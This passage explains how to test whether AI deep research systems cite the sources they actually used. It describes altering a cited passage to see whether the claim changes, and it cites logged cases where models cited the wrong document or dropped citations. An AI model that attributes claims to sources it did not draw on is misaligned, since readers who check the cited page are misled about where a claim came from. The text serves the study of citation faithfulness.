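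They mention a more direct test that they did not run, which is to change the relevant information in the cited document. If the fetched paper said the naps lasted thirty minutes, someone could change this to ninety and run the system again. A model that relied on the paper should then write "ninety", cite something else or fall back on its memory. If it still wrote "thirty" and cited the altered paper, the citation would be wrong, and the number would have come from somewhere else. This test takes far less computation than retraining a model without a document, but it requires control over what the system fetches, which users of a commercial product don't usually have.

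Some systems can't give faithful citations because the software searches for supporting documents only after the model has written its answer. Those documents can't have influenced the answer, though they may still support it.

Deep research products can lose track of a source even when the model took the claim from a document. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces citation errors in such systems to individual models. In one case, a researcher model wrote that PwC's billion-dollar investment in AI was roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The page it cited did not contain that percentage, so someone who checked only that page might have concluded that the model had invented it. In the log, the percentage appears in two of the model's other documents, a LinkedIn post and a PwC article, which it had not cited.

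In another case, a researcher model's notes gave average durations of 10 and 27 months for two parts of central banks' reserve portfolios and cited a World Bank document. The orchestrator kept the numbers but cited a different document. It also paraphrased a note based on Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders and dropped the citation. A model that rewrites another's notes has to carry over the sources as well as the facts, and it writes both in the same way.

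*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a log of actions is therefore not enough, and that a deep research system should link every key claim to the specific evidence for it and point out where sources disagree. Such links would help readers check support for a claim, because they would not have to search a long paper. The links would not by themselves show where the claim came from, because a model can write a claim first and then pick a suitable passage, just as it can pick a suitable paper. To find out whether the claim came from the passage, someone would still have to change the passage and see whether the claim changes.
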